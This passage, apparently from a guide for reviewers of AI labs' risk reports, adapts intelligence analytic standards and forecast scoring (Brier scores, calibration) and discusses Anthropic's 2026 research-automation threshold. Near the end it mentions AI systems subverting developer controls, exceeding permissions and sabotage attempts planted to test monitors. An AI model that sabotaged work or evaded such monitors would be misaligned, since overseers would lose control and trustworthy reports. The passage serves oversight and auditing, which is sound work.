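The closest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found that the best forecasters weighed opposing considerations more in their written explanations and drew more comparisons with similar past cases. The analytic standards reward weighing opposing considerations but have no separate requirement for comparisons with past cases. This suggests that a report's grade could be some indication of its accuracy, but the study examined forecasters' short notes, not finished reports.

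ODNI could settle much of this itself by comparing grades with outcomes. Its database of grades goes back years, and many of the graded products must contain forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Until someone makes that comparison, Lab L's regulator should treat a high grade as evidence only that the report is well explained.

### The trouble with a total

Eight of the nine standards have numerical grades, so a rater could add them up for a total out of 24. Van Gelder doesn't know whether ODNI does this, but says managers will be tempted to. The total can mislead, because a report with terrible logic that is excellent on the other seven standards scores 21, while a report that is good on all eight scores only 16. Multiplying the grades instead would give the illogical report zero, but would also give zero to a well-argued report without a chart.

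Mark Burgman, one of the researchers in the Melbourne study, has proposed using rules instead. For example, a report might be rated excellent overall only if its logic is excellent and everything else is at least "good". Someone still has to choose the rules, but readers can see and dispute them, whereas a simple total implicitly gives charts the same weight as logic.

Reviewers can also start from full marks and subtract for specific faults, much as METR did when it listed its objections to Anthropic's reports by severity. This can be quicker, because an experienced reviewer often spots the worst problem early. It also shows the lab what to fix. But it gives less credit for doing something well, so it is less useful for training.

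### Three reviews of one assessment

An unusually public argument about grading concerns a US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. In January 2017, the agencies concluded that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that Putin had "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in that judgment, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence.

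ODNI wrote in the published version that it "does not and cannot include the full supporting information", so the public could not check the sources. Three official reviews later examined the most highly classified version.

The first was the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, a bipartisan review published in April 2020 under a Republican chairman, Richard Burr. Its staff read the underlying intelligence reports and interviewed the people who wrote the assessment. The committee found no significant problems with the analysts' methods and called the disagreement over confidence "reasonable, transparent, and openly debated". All the witnesses said they had seen no political pressure. However, the committee acknowledged that it had to rely on the agencies to report the most sensitive information accurately.

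The second was the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), which the agency's analysis directorate wrote on the orders of director John Ratcliffe. The reviewers found much of the assessment "robust" and more rigorous than most. The assessment cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources. But its drafters had less than a week to write it, and other agencies had less than two days to agree on the text.

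The CIA reviewers concluded that the "aspired" judgment did not deserve high confidence. It relied mainly on one secret report, but under the standard in the assessment's own annex, high confidence generally required "high-quality information from multiple sources". The assessment also omitted credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The two leaders of the CIA's Russia center had asked for the judgment to be removed because it was weakly supported and unnecessary.

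Republican staff wrote the third, the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025). They began it in 2017 and last updated it in September 2020, but it stayed secret until July 2025. The committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) records that they spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources. They too found most of the judgments sound, but according to Pentchoukov (2025), they thought the "aspired" judgment violated six analytic standards and depended on three substandard intelligence reports.

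Much of the argument was about a fragment of one sentence in the secret report, which described Trump as the candidate "whose victory Putin was counting on". This could mean that Putin wanted Trump to win or simply expected it. A senior CIA officer remarked that "five people read it five ways". House staff thought policymakers should have seen the other plausible readings. The CIA reviewers thought the authors' reading was most consistent with the raw intelligence, but agreed that the wording was ambiguous.

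| | Senate Intelligence Committee | CIA | House Intelligence Committee staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment as a whole** | Sound | Defensible | Most judgments sound |
| **High confidence in "aspired"** | Reasonable, as was moderate confidence | Too high | Unjustified |
| **Other explanations** | Short deadline helped prevent a formal comparison | None explored | Authors failed to offer plausible ones |
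| **Steele dossier** | Not used in the main text or to support any judgment | Main text referred to it in support of "aspired" | Main text referred to it |

The Steele dossier was a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia that a former British intelligence officer compiled for Trump's opponents. The agencies summarized it in an annex.

### What the critics said

Critics objected to the 2025 reviews partly because of how officials presented them. The Japan Times reports that when Ratcliffe released the CIA review, he accused Obama-era officials of having "manipulated intelligence" and did not mention that the review supported the assessment's overall conclusion. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused him of encouraging people to rewrite history. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that Ratcliffe had opposed the Russia investigation as a member of Congress.

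Brian Taylor, a political scientist at Syracuse University, objected that the CIA review did not address the evidence of Russian interference (Maxwell School, *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report Criticizing Investigation of Russia’s Support*, 2025). His objection is a fair warning against treating the review as a refutation of the assessment, but the reviewers had set out to judge how the analysts worked, not whether they were right.

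emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* points out that the House report's first finding was that most of the intelligence assessment's judgments were sound. Yet in ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), the director, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the House report as evidence of a "treasonous conspiracy". An opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) accused her of abandoning the standards she invoked. emptywheel, a site hostile to Trump, also criticizes the House report, arguing that House staff ignored most of what emerged after December 2016 but used later evidence when it helped their case. In their *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025), the House Intelligence Committee Democrats replied that at least four earlier investigations had reaffirmed the assessment.

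Supporters of the House report could make a similar complaint about the Senate review, which excused missing analysis because time was short, instead of counting it as a fault. The complaint would be fair, because an incomplete assessment is no more useful to readers who know it was written in a hurry.

### Why the reviewers disagreed

The three reviews agreed on more than the headlines suggested. All of them accepted most of the assessment, and their sharpest disagreements were about one judgment. A single grade for the whole document would have hidden that pattern, so Lab L's raters should score each main judgment separately.

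The reviewers also asked different questions about that judgment. The Senate committee considered whether the agencies had debated their disagreement honestly and shown it to readers. The CIA compared the phrase "high confidence" with its definition in the assessment's annex. Both are reasonable interpretations of the standards, but the CIA's check is easier to repeat. The CIA's reviewers probably had the better argument on this judgment, especially since NSA analysts had objected to the thin sourcing during drafting.

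The dispute over the dossier should have been easier to settle, because anyone with the document could check it. The Senate committee may have meant that the authors mentioned the dossier in the main text without relying on its contents. If reviewers cited the exact passage behind each score, readers with access could resolve such disputes in minutes.

Access may explain some of the remaining differences. House staff could check every citation and saw some other intelligence, but they could not search the agencies' reporting more widely. The committee acknowledged that it "would have no way of knowing" about relevant reports that nobody had cited or given to it. The CIA could search its own files. A reviewer who saw only what Lab L chose to cite should disclose that alongside the score.

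Politics clearly affected how people used the reviews, but party alone doesn't explain the findings, since Republicans led both congressional committees. A regulator can reduce the problem by choosing raters with different political sympathies and publishing each rater's scores separately. It should also publish the scores of reports that pass. RedState (2026), a partisan site, quotes the CIA's statement that a presidential advisory board reviewed hundreds of products before identifying the ones the agency retracted or revised in February. Without grades for the others, outsiders can't tell whether the board applied the same standard to all.

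Even fair raters can miss political pressure if they see only the finished text. The ombuds's January 2021 report found that political concerns had distorted some analysis, but it also concluded, within the limits of the review, that ODNI's published products had met the analytic standards. Raters of Lab L's report would need the drafts and interviews to find out whether an executive had softened the forecast.

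### A checklist for an AI developer's report

The checklist below adapts the official standards for a lab. It has no item on charts, and it has separate items for evidence and methods because Melbourne raters disliked having to give one grade for both. For each main judgment, a rater gives 2 points if the report has everything in the second column, 1 if it has only part of it, and 0 if it has none.

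| Item | What earns 2 points | Can a public reader score it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood*** | A precise event, a deadline and a numerical range | Yes |
| **Confidence** | The main reasons for doubt, and how far new evidence could move the estimate | Yes |
| **Assumptions*** | Each important assumption, and what follows if it is wrong | Yes |
| **Alternatives** | The strongest rival explanation and the evidence for it | Yes |
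| **Change** | How the judgment differs from the last report's, and why | Yes |
| **Evidence*** | The size, age and gaps of each main source | Only if the lab publishes these details |
| **Methods** | How the lab ran each test, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities | Only if the lab publishes these details |
| **Contrary results*** | Every significant result that counts against the judgment | No |
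| **Public wording** | A published judgment that gives readers the same impression as the confidential one | No |

The asterisks mark essential items. A judgment that scores zero on any of them fails, however many points it earns elsewhere. A public reader who finds a redaction should write "not scored" instead of zero, because a reviewer with full access may find a good answer in the redacted text.

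Lab L's published forecast about M gets 1 point for likelihood. The six-month deadline is clear, but "pace" is ambiguous and the public version gives no numerical range. Lab L never says that it uses US analysts' scale for "very unlikely", so a rater shouldn't give it a point by assuming that it does.

Lab L gets 0 for assumptions, and the forecast fails, if the public version lists the benchmark, the survey and the logs but never explains why they should predict the next six months. The lab could fix this without revealing anything about M's design by adding two sentences: "We assume that our benchmark resembles our researchers' real work. If M helps much more with real work than with the benchmark, the chance of a doubling could be as high as 40%." This would earn 1 point, because it covers only one of the assumptions behind the forecast. For the second point, Lab L would also have to explain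 what happens if staff are poor judges of M, if the team missing from the logs uses it heavily, or if M improves quickly.

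## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

A report can satisfy every item on a checklist and still make wrong predictions. If Lab L has issued several reports, a reviewer can list the predictions in the older ones and compare them with what happened.

Intelligence agencies seldom compare their forecasts with outcomes systematically. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, wrote that many people in the US agencies resisted scientific measurement of accuracy and preferred to evaluate analysis through critical reviews. They warned that experts who rely only on such reviews often learn the wrong lessons. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, also identified practical obstacles: analysts seldom use numbers, agencies don't routinely track outcomes, and some people may be nervous about what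 a scorecard would show.

### Turning old reports into a scorecard

The procedure has six steps:

1. Copy every forecast out of the old reports. Set aside those that begin with "if", unless the condition came true.
2. Give each forecast a deadline and a test for deciding whether the event happened.
3. Turn any words of probability into numbers.
4. Ask two people who have not seen the probabilities to decide, separately, what happened.
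5. Calculate a score.
6. Compare it with the score of a simple rule that needs no expertise.

The second step takes the most work. ODNI asks US analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, but Lab L's forecast is vague about the nature of the outcome. The reviewer could settle on this question: "Will the lab's capability index rise by at least twice as many points in the next six months as it did in an average half-year of 2025?" The lab's writers should agree to the wording before anyone knows the answer. If they meant researchers' productivity rather than the capability index, the reviewer would be scoring a forecast they never made.

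For the third step, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) suggests that researchers could use the midpoint of each term's official range. The midpoint of "very unlikely" is 12.5% on the US scale but 5% on the climate panel's, so it's much better to get a number from the forecast's writers at the time.

A simple rule for the last step might use the lab's history. Suppose the pace has not doubled in any of the past ten half-years. A common formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record, so the chance of a doubling in the next half-year is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%. If Lab L's analysts aren't more accurate than this rule over many forecasts, their benchmarks and surveys are adding little to their accuracy.

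### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one forecast, it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lab L's 12.5% would score

(0.125 − 1)² ≈ 0.77 if the pace doubles

(0.125 − 0)² ≈ 0.016 if it does not

A reviewer averages the scores of many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

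Because the score squares each error, forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they really believe. If Lab L's analysts believe 12.5% and report it, they can expect a score of about 0.109. If they report 5% to sound reassuring, they can expect a worse score of about 0.115. The difference is small, so a lab that cares more about a reassuring headline than its long-run average may still understate the risk.

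A single outcome is weak evidence of how good the analysts are. For example, a critic might put the chance of the pace doubling at 40%, compared with Lab L's 12.5%. If the pace doesn't double, which both sides thought more likely, the outcome favors Lab L by only about 1.5 to 1 (0.875/0.6). If it does double, the outcome favors the critic by 3.2 to 1 (0.4/0.125), which is stronger evidence but not enough to justify dismissing a team of analysts.

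Twenty forecasts are much more informative. Suppose Lab L gives 12.5% to each of 20 unrelated events, and three or fewer happen. That result has about a 77% chance if 12.5% was right, but less than a 2% chance if the true figure was 40%. If the events all depend on how good M's successor turns out to be, the 20 forecasts are closer to one forecast than to 20 as evidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

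An average Brier score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. A lab is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply, so about four out of 40 events that it calls 10% likely should occur. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't.

A forecaster can be good at calibration but not discrimination, or the reverse. If it rains on 40% of days, someone who forecasts a 40% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Someone who says 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. The second forecaster is more useful, because a listener who learns the pattern can correct the numbers.

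Statisticians can split the average Brier score into these parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. It equals the score of a forecaster who knew the overall frequency in advance and used it as every forecast, so it serves as a baseline. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the events happen.

### How Canadian analysts did

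The best evidence on real intelligence forecasts comes from the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal drafts, then removed the numbers from the finished reports. In one draft, they wrote that two countries were "very unlikely" to start a war within six months and recorded the chance as one in ten.

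Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of these forecasts. The average Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of events as the probability would have scored 0.240, so the analysts did about 70% better. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. For a randomly chosen pair of one event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts would have given the higher probability to the one that happened about 94% of the time. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

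When the analysts erred, they were usually underconfident. Things they called likely happened more often than they said, and things they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of this afterward by moving each number to a more extreme point on the division's scale, so that 75% became 90% and 10% became zero. The typical gap between forecast and frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They advise other organizations to study their own records before copying the correction. An AI lab should be especially wary, since a rule that turns a 10% chance of disaster into zero could be very harmful.

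The main doubt about the study is which forecasts it counted. Analysts in the division decided which of their 3,881 judgments were forecasts, and their managers had the final say. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words such as "could", which were too vague to be given a number, and a fifth of those with numbers had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes left both groups out of the main result. The score rose but was still good when they gave partial credit for the unclear outcomes (0.090) and, in a separate test, when they treated every vague forecast as 50% (0.097).

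The outcomes were judged more independently, by two experts from outside the division. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both examined.

Forecasts can also be accurate because the questions were easy, such as whether a stable government will survive the next six months. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), a follow-up by the same two researchers, found no support for this explanation. It covered 3,622 forecasts, of which the researchers could score 2,013, translating words such as "likely" into numbers. Accuracy was again very good, and forecasts that analysts had singled out as key judgments did as well as the rest.

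Professional analysts can forecast well, at least in one small Canadian unit that wrote down numerical forecasts and had to defend them to managers. This is encouraging for AI labs, but the unit's record doesn't show that a lab's forecasts are good. A lab's analysts forecast a technology that changes every few months, and they work for the company that sells it.

### Scoring vague text

Most reports have no numerical probabilities on file, so a reviewer has to infer them from the prose. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for doing this. The researchers extracted each forecast event, keeping close to the original wording. Several readers then estimated the probability that the document implied for each event, setting aside their own beliefs. Separate raters, who saw neither the document nor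 the probabilities, researched whether each event had happened.

The test of the method covered 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defense publisher Jane's, and the declassified key judgments of two US National Intelligence Estimates. Together they contained forecasts of 237 events. Readers mostly agreed on the probabilities the text implied, though one reader's estimates averaged 71% and another's 62%.

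A forecast can't be scored when people disagree about both the probability it expressed and whether the event happened. For example, the 2007 estimate on Iraq described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Based on this wording, three readers put the chance that Turkey would succeed at 70%, 50% and 30%. Two raters then disagreed about whether Turkey had succeeded.

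Lehner and colleagues could determine the outcomes of 187 events. The probabilities implied by the documents averaged 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that didn't, which is a fairly weak separation between the two. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for always forecasting 50%. Calibration was better, with observed frequencies differing from the forecast probabilities by about 11 percentage points on average.

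These results are less certain than the Canadian ones. When two raters both gave a definite answer about an event, they agreed only 79% of the time, so some of the apparent forecasting errors may be raters' mistakes about what happened. For 11 of the documents, the readers also inferred probabilities after the forecast period had ended, and someone who knows that an event happened may read a stronger prediction of it into the text.

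Lab L's reviewer can use the method on old reports but should avoid needing it for new ones. For an old phrase such as "we do not expect major gains", three readers who know nothing about M's later performance could each write down the probability they think it implies. If their answers range from 5% to 45%, the reviewer should record that the lab made no usable forecast. The reviewer should also count how often this happens, so that the lab doesn't get credit for accuracy when its predictions were too vague to check.

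### Reports and a prediction market

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. US intelligence agencies had an internal market that used points instead of money. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared its accuracy with that of 41 reports that were widely considered high quality.

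The researchers wrote 99 questions from statements in the reports, usually replacing vague phrases with testable ones. In a made-up example, "widespread internal violence" becomes a clash between two groups that kills at least 100 people within a week. Government reviewers who had no other part in the study checked the wording. The market's administrators judged the outcomes, and five experienced analysts inferred probabilities from the reports.

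The market's forecasts were off by an average of 0.302, and the probabilities inferred from the reports were off by 0.416. The market had newer information because its administrators posted the questions weeks or months after the reports came out. But its advantage in accuracy was largest for the questions posted soonest after the reports, which is the opposite of what newer information would produce.

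Mandel reanalyzed the data and argues that the study mostly compared the market with five people doing an awkward task. The five readers had given their own forecasts before reading each report, and the probabilities they then inferred from the report had a correlation of 0.52 with those forecasts. Their own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188, while the inferred probabilities did worse, at 0.252. The correlation is less damaging to the study than it looks, since a knowledgeable reader and a good report should often agree. Mandel's broader objection is still strong, because the readers' inferred probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more on over a quarter of the questions with at least two readers. Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*.

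Giving every question the same probability, anywhere from 10% to 30%, would have beaten the market, the reports and the readers' first guesses, though neither side dwells on this. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so this simple rule would have had a Brier score of about 0.16 or better. The comparison is rough, because Mandel counted a question once for each reader. Still, it is a useful warning for anyone reading a lab's risk report, which is largely a list of dramatic events. Readers tend to overestimate the probability of a dramatic event when a report discusses it in detail.

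### Catastrophes are too rare to score

None of this works for the risks that matter most. Suppose a lab says that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is below 0.1% a year. If the true risk is *p* a year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that a clean record fails to rule out, at the usual 95% level, is the *p* for which this chance is 5%. For small risks, that works out at

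*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To support a claim that the annual risk is below 0.1%, the lab would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Five years without one would still be consistent with a risk of up to 45% a year. The 45% figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut is too rough for so few years.

Pooling the records of several companies helps, but it still can't rule out fairly large risks. Ten labs with five safe years each have 50 lab-years between them, which would rule out only risks above about 6% per lab per year. Even that limit is optimistic, because the labs use similar methods, so their years aren't independent, and five safe years with weak models are little evidence of how safe a stronger one would be.

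The Brier score also does little to distinguish between tiny probabilities. If a catastrophe happened, a lab that had put the chance at 1 in 100 would score 0.980, and one that had said 1 in 10,000 would score 0.9998. The scores are nearly identical, although the second lab was far more wrong. A logarithmic score separates them better, though it can't make up for a lack of events to score. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the lab gave to what happened, with the minus sign dropped, so the labs would score 4.6 and 9.2.

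### What a reviewer can score sooner

A lab can make other forecasts whose outcomes will be known within months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research and how well people oversee it. They include test results, staff surveys, the time researchers spend on different tasks, and incidents in which an AI system subverts its developer's controls. The paper recommends that companies track these measures, and a company that does so could also forecast them.

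Lab L might start with four forecasts:

| Subject | Forecast | How the lab could distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a capability threshold | 30% chance that one of our models can finish a typical two-day research task by June 30 | Postpone the test until July |
| Test result | 80% chance that M's successor solves between 33 and 45 of the 60 benchmark tasks | Give the model poor tools |
| Number of incidents | 70% chance of fewer than five confirmed cases this quarter of M exceeding its permissions | Investigate fewer suspicious cases |
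| Safeguard failures | 90% chance that our monitors catch at least 170 of 200 planted sabotage attempts | Plant obvious attempts |

The forecast about safeguards is probably the most valuable, because it tests one step in an estimate of catastrophic risk without waiting for a disaster. Suppose Lab L estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000 partly by assuming that its monitors would miss one sabotage attempt in ten. In a week-long trial with 200 planted attempts, they should miss about 20. If they miss 60, that step was three times too optimistic, and the overall risk estimate rises to 3 in 10,000.

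The trial doesn't measure how often M would attempt sabotage, and a real attempt by a capable model may be harder to spot than one an engineer invented. Chan and colleagues suggest checking past work for errors that human reviewers missed. They think this would take companies more effort than their other measures of oversight, but it would catch mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

A rise in a lab's incident count may mean that the lab has more problems or that it has become better at finding them, so the reviewer should ask for the number of cases investigated as well as the number confirmed. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for such figures, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

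If Lab L can't predict the results of its own tests three months ahead, a regulator has strong reason to doubt its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Good scores on these questions would not prove that the lab can estimate that chance, because a team might be excellent at predicting benchmark results and hopeless at imagining how a model could escape control.

### Scoring forecasts that stay secret

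Many of these forecasts would interest competitors. For example, a lab's guess about its next model's benchmark score reveals roughly how good it expects the model to be. A reviewer with full access can still score the forecasts if the lab seals them with a cryptographic fingerprint on the day it makes them. When the deadlines pass, the reviewer opens the file, determines what happened and publishes only totals.

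A useful public statement would be short: "The lab made 60 forecasts due this year, and we could resolve 52 of them. The average Brier score was 0.14, compared with 0.19 for simple extrapolation. Of the 15 events that the lab called 5–20% likely, four happened." Readers would learn how accurate and how clear the lab's forecasts were without learning anything about a particular model.

The totals have to cover enough forecasts that readers can't work out the individual ones. If the reviewer published a score for the forecast about M alone, every competitor could infer from the 0.77 that the pace had doubled.

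A lab could game this system by adding easy questions. Suppose Lab L makes 20 hard forecasts, says 50% each time, and half the events happen. Its score is 0.25, which shows no skill. It then adds 80 forecasts of very unlikely events, such as M solving every benchmark task by Friday, and gives each a 1% chance. None of them happens, and its average score improves to 0.05.

Comparing the score with the overall frequency of events doesn't reveal the trick. Only 10 of the 100 events happened, so someone who said 10% every time would have scored 0.09. Lab L appears to have beaten that baseline by 44%, even though its analysts have shown only that they can recognize an absurd event.

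The best way to keep a lab from choosing only easy questions is to have someone else write some of them. The reviewer could write half and publish a separate score for each half. The reviewer could also ask a few outsiders with no inside information to answer the same questions, which would show how hard each one was. If the outsiders also give an event a 1% chance, the lab gets no credit for its own 1% forecast. For sensitive questions, these forecasters would have to be people who already have access, such as the reviewer's own staff.

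Reviewers should also record their own probabilities before the outcome is known. A reviewer who thinks Lab L's 12.5% is too low, but doesn't write down a higher number, could easily misremember their forecast as more accurate than it was.

Lab L also controls some of the outcomes. It could delay a test or stop counting a type of incident. If a deadline passes without the promised test, the reviewer should run the test if possible, and otherwise list the forecast publicly as unresolved. Lab L's influence can also be harmless, or even welcome, as when the analysts warn that M may double the pace and the executives respond by restricting M. The forecast will then look wrong because the executives acted on it, so the reviewer should note such cases separately rather than count them against the analysts.

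### Anthropic's threshold, August to November 2026

Anthropic's public statements about its research-automation threshold show how hard it can be to score a company's record, even when everyone is discussing the same event. Anthropic published its Risk Report on August 14, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's position that its research was not yet moving twice as fast.

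Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces what Anthropic then told investors. On October 26 it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, which means that at least one earlier judgment about the company's pace was wrong or late. In the same filing, it also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

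On November 5, METR said that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly already crossed the threshold. This did not firmly contradict the August report. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. A day later, Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, went further, concluding from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it.

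On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the technical document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns the company's direction and the second a single model.

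Was the August report wrong? It gave the public no probability to score, and it described the present rather than predicting November. Suppose, though, that Anthropic had put a 30% chance in August on having crossed the threshold by mid-November. The score would depend on how the question defined "crossed":

| Test for deciding | Answer by mid-November | Score for a 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic says that it has met the threshold | Yes | 0.49 |
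| METR's central estimate on one capability index is at least 2 | No, it was 1.9 | 0.09 |
| Anthropic says that a model it has released meets the threshold | No | 0.09 |
| Independent experts agree that the pace has doubled because of AI | Unclear | None |

The index figure is much less certain than a yes-or-no answer suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives it a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that other reasonable analyses produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. A forecaster in August would therefore have needed to specify the index, models, baseline period and method as well as the number 2.

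The policy's other conditions add more room for argument. One concerns whether automation is a substantial cause of the doubling. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which METR called substantially uncertain. The policy also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. An outsider can't check "plausible" or "likely" against a measurement.

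### Why expectations are hard to score

The biggest difficulty is that Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes a doubling or expects one. People at the company can change their expectations quickly, even if the models stay the same. A forecast that Anthropic will meet the threshold by December is therefore partly a forecast of the company's own future opinion, and the company decides when to announce that opinion.

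Later events can't easily show that the decision was mistaken either. If the pace hasn't doubled by the end of 2027, Anthropic could reasonably reply that the expectation was sound in November 2026 and that something changed. It could also reply that it never gave a date. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when.

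The threshold should still include expectations. Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a threshold that required proof would be easy to score but would trigger safeguards too late. The lab should also attach a forecast that somebody can check. In November, for instance, Anthropic could have added: "We put a 75% chance on our capability index rising at least twice as fast over the next 12 months as it did in the baseline period."

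Anthropic may already have forecasts that could be scored. According to Zinner, METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep such forecasts from competitors, but it could still seal them now and let METR's team score them next year. Readers would eventually learn whether the expectations behind the November decision were accurate.

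Leaders of other companies have made predictions that are even harder to score. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Altman gave a date but no probability, and neither man specified a test for what counts as an automated researcher. Altman also announced in 2025 that OpenAI's goal was to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026. That date has passed, but a goal isn't a forecast, because a company may aim for something it expects to miss. A reviewer at OpenAI could ask its staff today for the probability that an AI system will complete a named set of research projects without human help by the end of 2028, then seal their answers.

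## Reporting the verdict to people who cannot see the evidence

Lab L's reviewer has now checked the records, the wording, the argument and the lab's past forecasts. The public will see perhaps a page about this work. If the page contains only "we reviewed the report and broadly agree with it", readers cannot tell whether the reviewer spent three months at the lab or an afternoon reading a summary.

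### What to put in the verdict

A useful verdict covers seven things:

1. The judgment under review, and the version of the report that contains it.
2. The dates of the review and of the evidence.
3. The access the lab gave, and the requests it refused.
4. The methods, such as how many records the reviewers sampled and how many people they interviewed.
5. The findings, with probabilities where possible.
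6. Any disagreement among the reviewers.
7. How far each finding depends on material that readers can't see.

Lab L could let its reviewer publish all seven without revealing anything about M's design. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar standard structure. It also recommends that auditors list the conditions under which their conclusions hold, because a change to a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days. A verdict on M should lapse if the lab gives M much better tools.

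METR opens each review with a short statement of what the company had the right to redact and whether it used that right. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues also disclosed that they had made minor changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from Anthropic. Such changes are worth disclosing in any verdict, since a company that can't change a reviewer's conclusion may still get the wording softened.

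A statement about redactions can be accurate and still mislead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the survey of 16 staff, noted that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on private test suites, internal monitoring and the survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company can avoid redactions by never putting the sensitive material in its report. The reviewer should therefore describe all the important evidence missing from the public version, whether the lab blacked it out or never included it.

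The number of redactions isn't very informative. METR (2026) recorded in its March review that it had seen five passages that were left out of the public version of Anthropic's sabotage report. Those could be five numbers or five pages of argument, and readers need to know which claims the passages supported.

### Tearlines

Intelligence agencies often have to warn people about a threat without revealing how they learned of it. One solution is a tearline, a less secret version of a report that traditionally sat below a printed line so that someone could tear it off and pass it on. The part above the line might describe what an informant in a smuggling gang told a case officer on Tuesday. The tearline would warn port police that a shipment of explosives may arrive this week, which is all they need to search for it.

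ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (ICD 208) requires agencies to write tearlines, the sanitized versions of their reports, at the lowest classification that still protects their sources and methods. A tearline must be consistent with the original report in its facts, judgments, confidence levels and language of probability. When two equally credible reports contain similar information, analysts should use the less classified one. Lab L could adopt that last rule by citing a public benchmark wherever it supports the same point as a private one.

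In October 2002, the CIA released the agencies' public paper on Iraq days after the secret estimate, and the two versions didn't match. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the public paper had left out phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which made opinions look like facts. It had also left out an admission that analysts had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile, and readers could not tell which agencies disagreed with the main view. It's hard to see how keeping any of those words could have exposed an informant.

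A reviewer with both versions of Lab L's report can check for this by going through the main judgments one at a time:

1. Match each public sentence to the confidential text behind it.
2. Compare the facts, the judgment, the likelihood and the confidence.
3. Check that the important caveats and dissents are still there.
4. Sort the missing evidence by which way it points.

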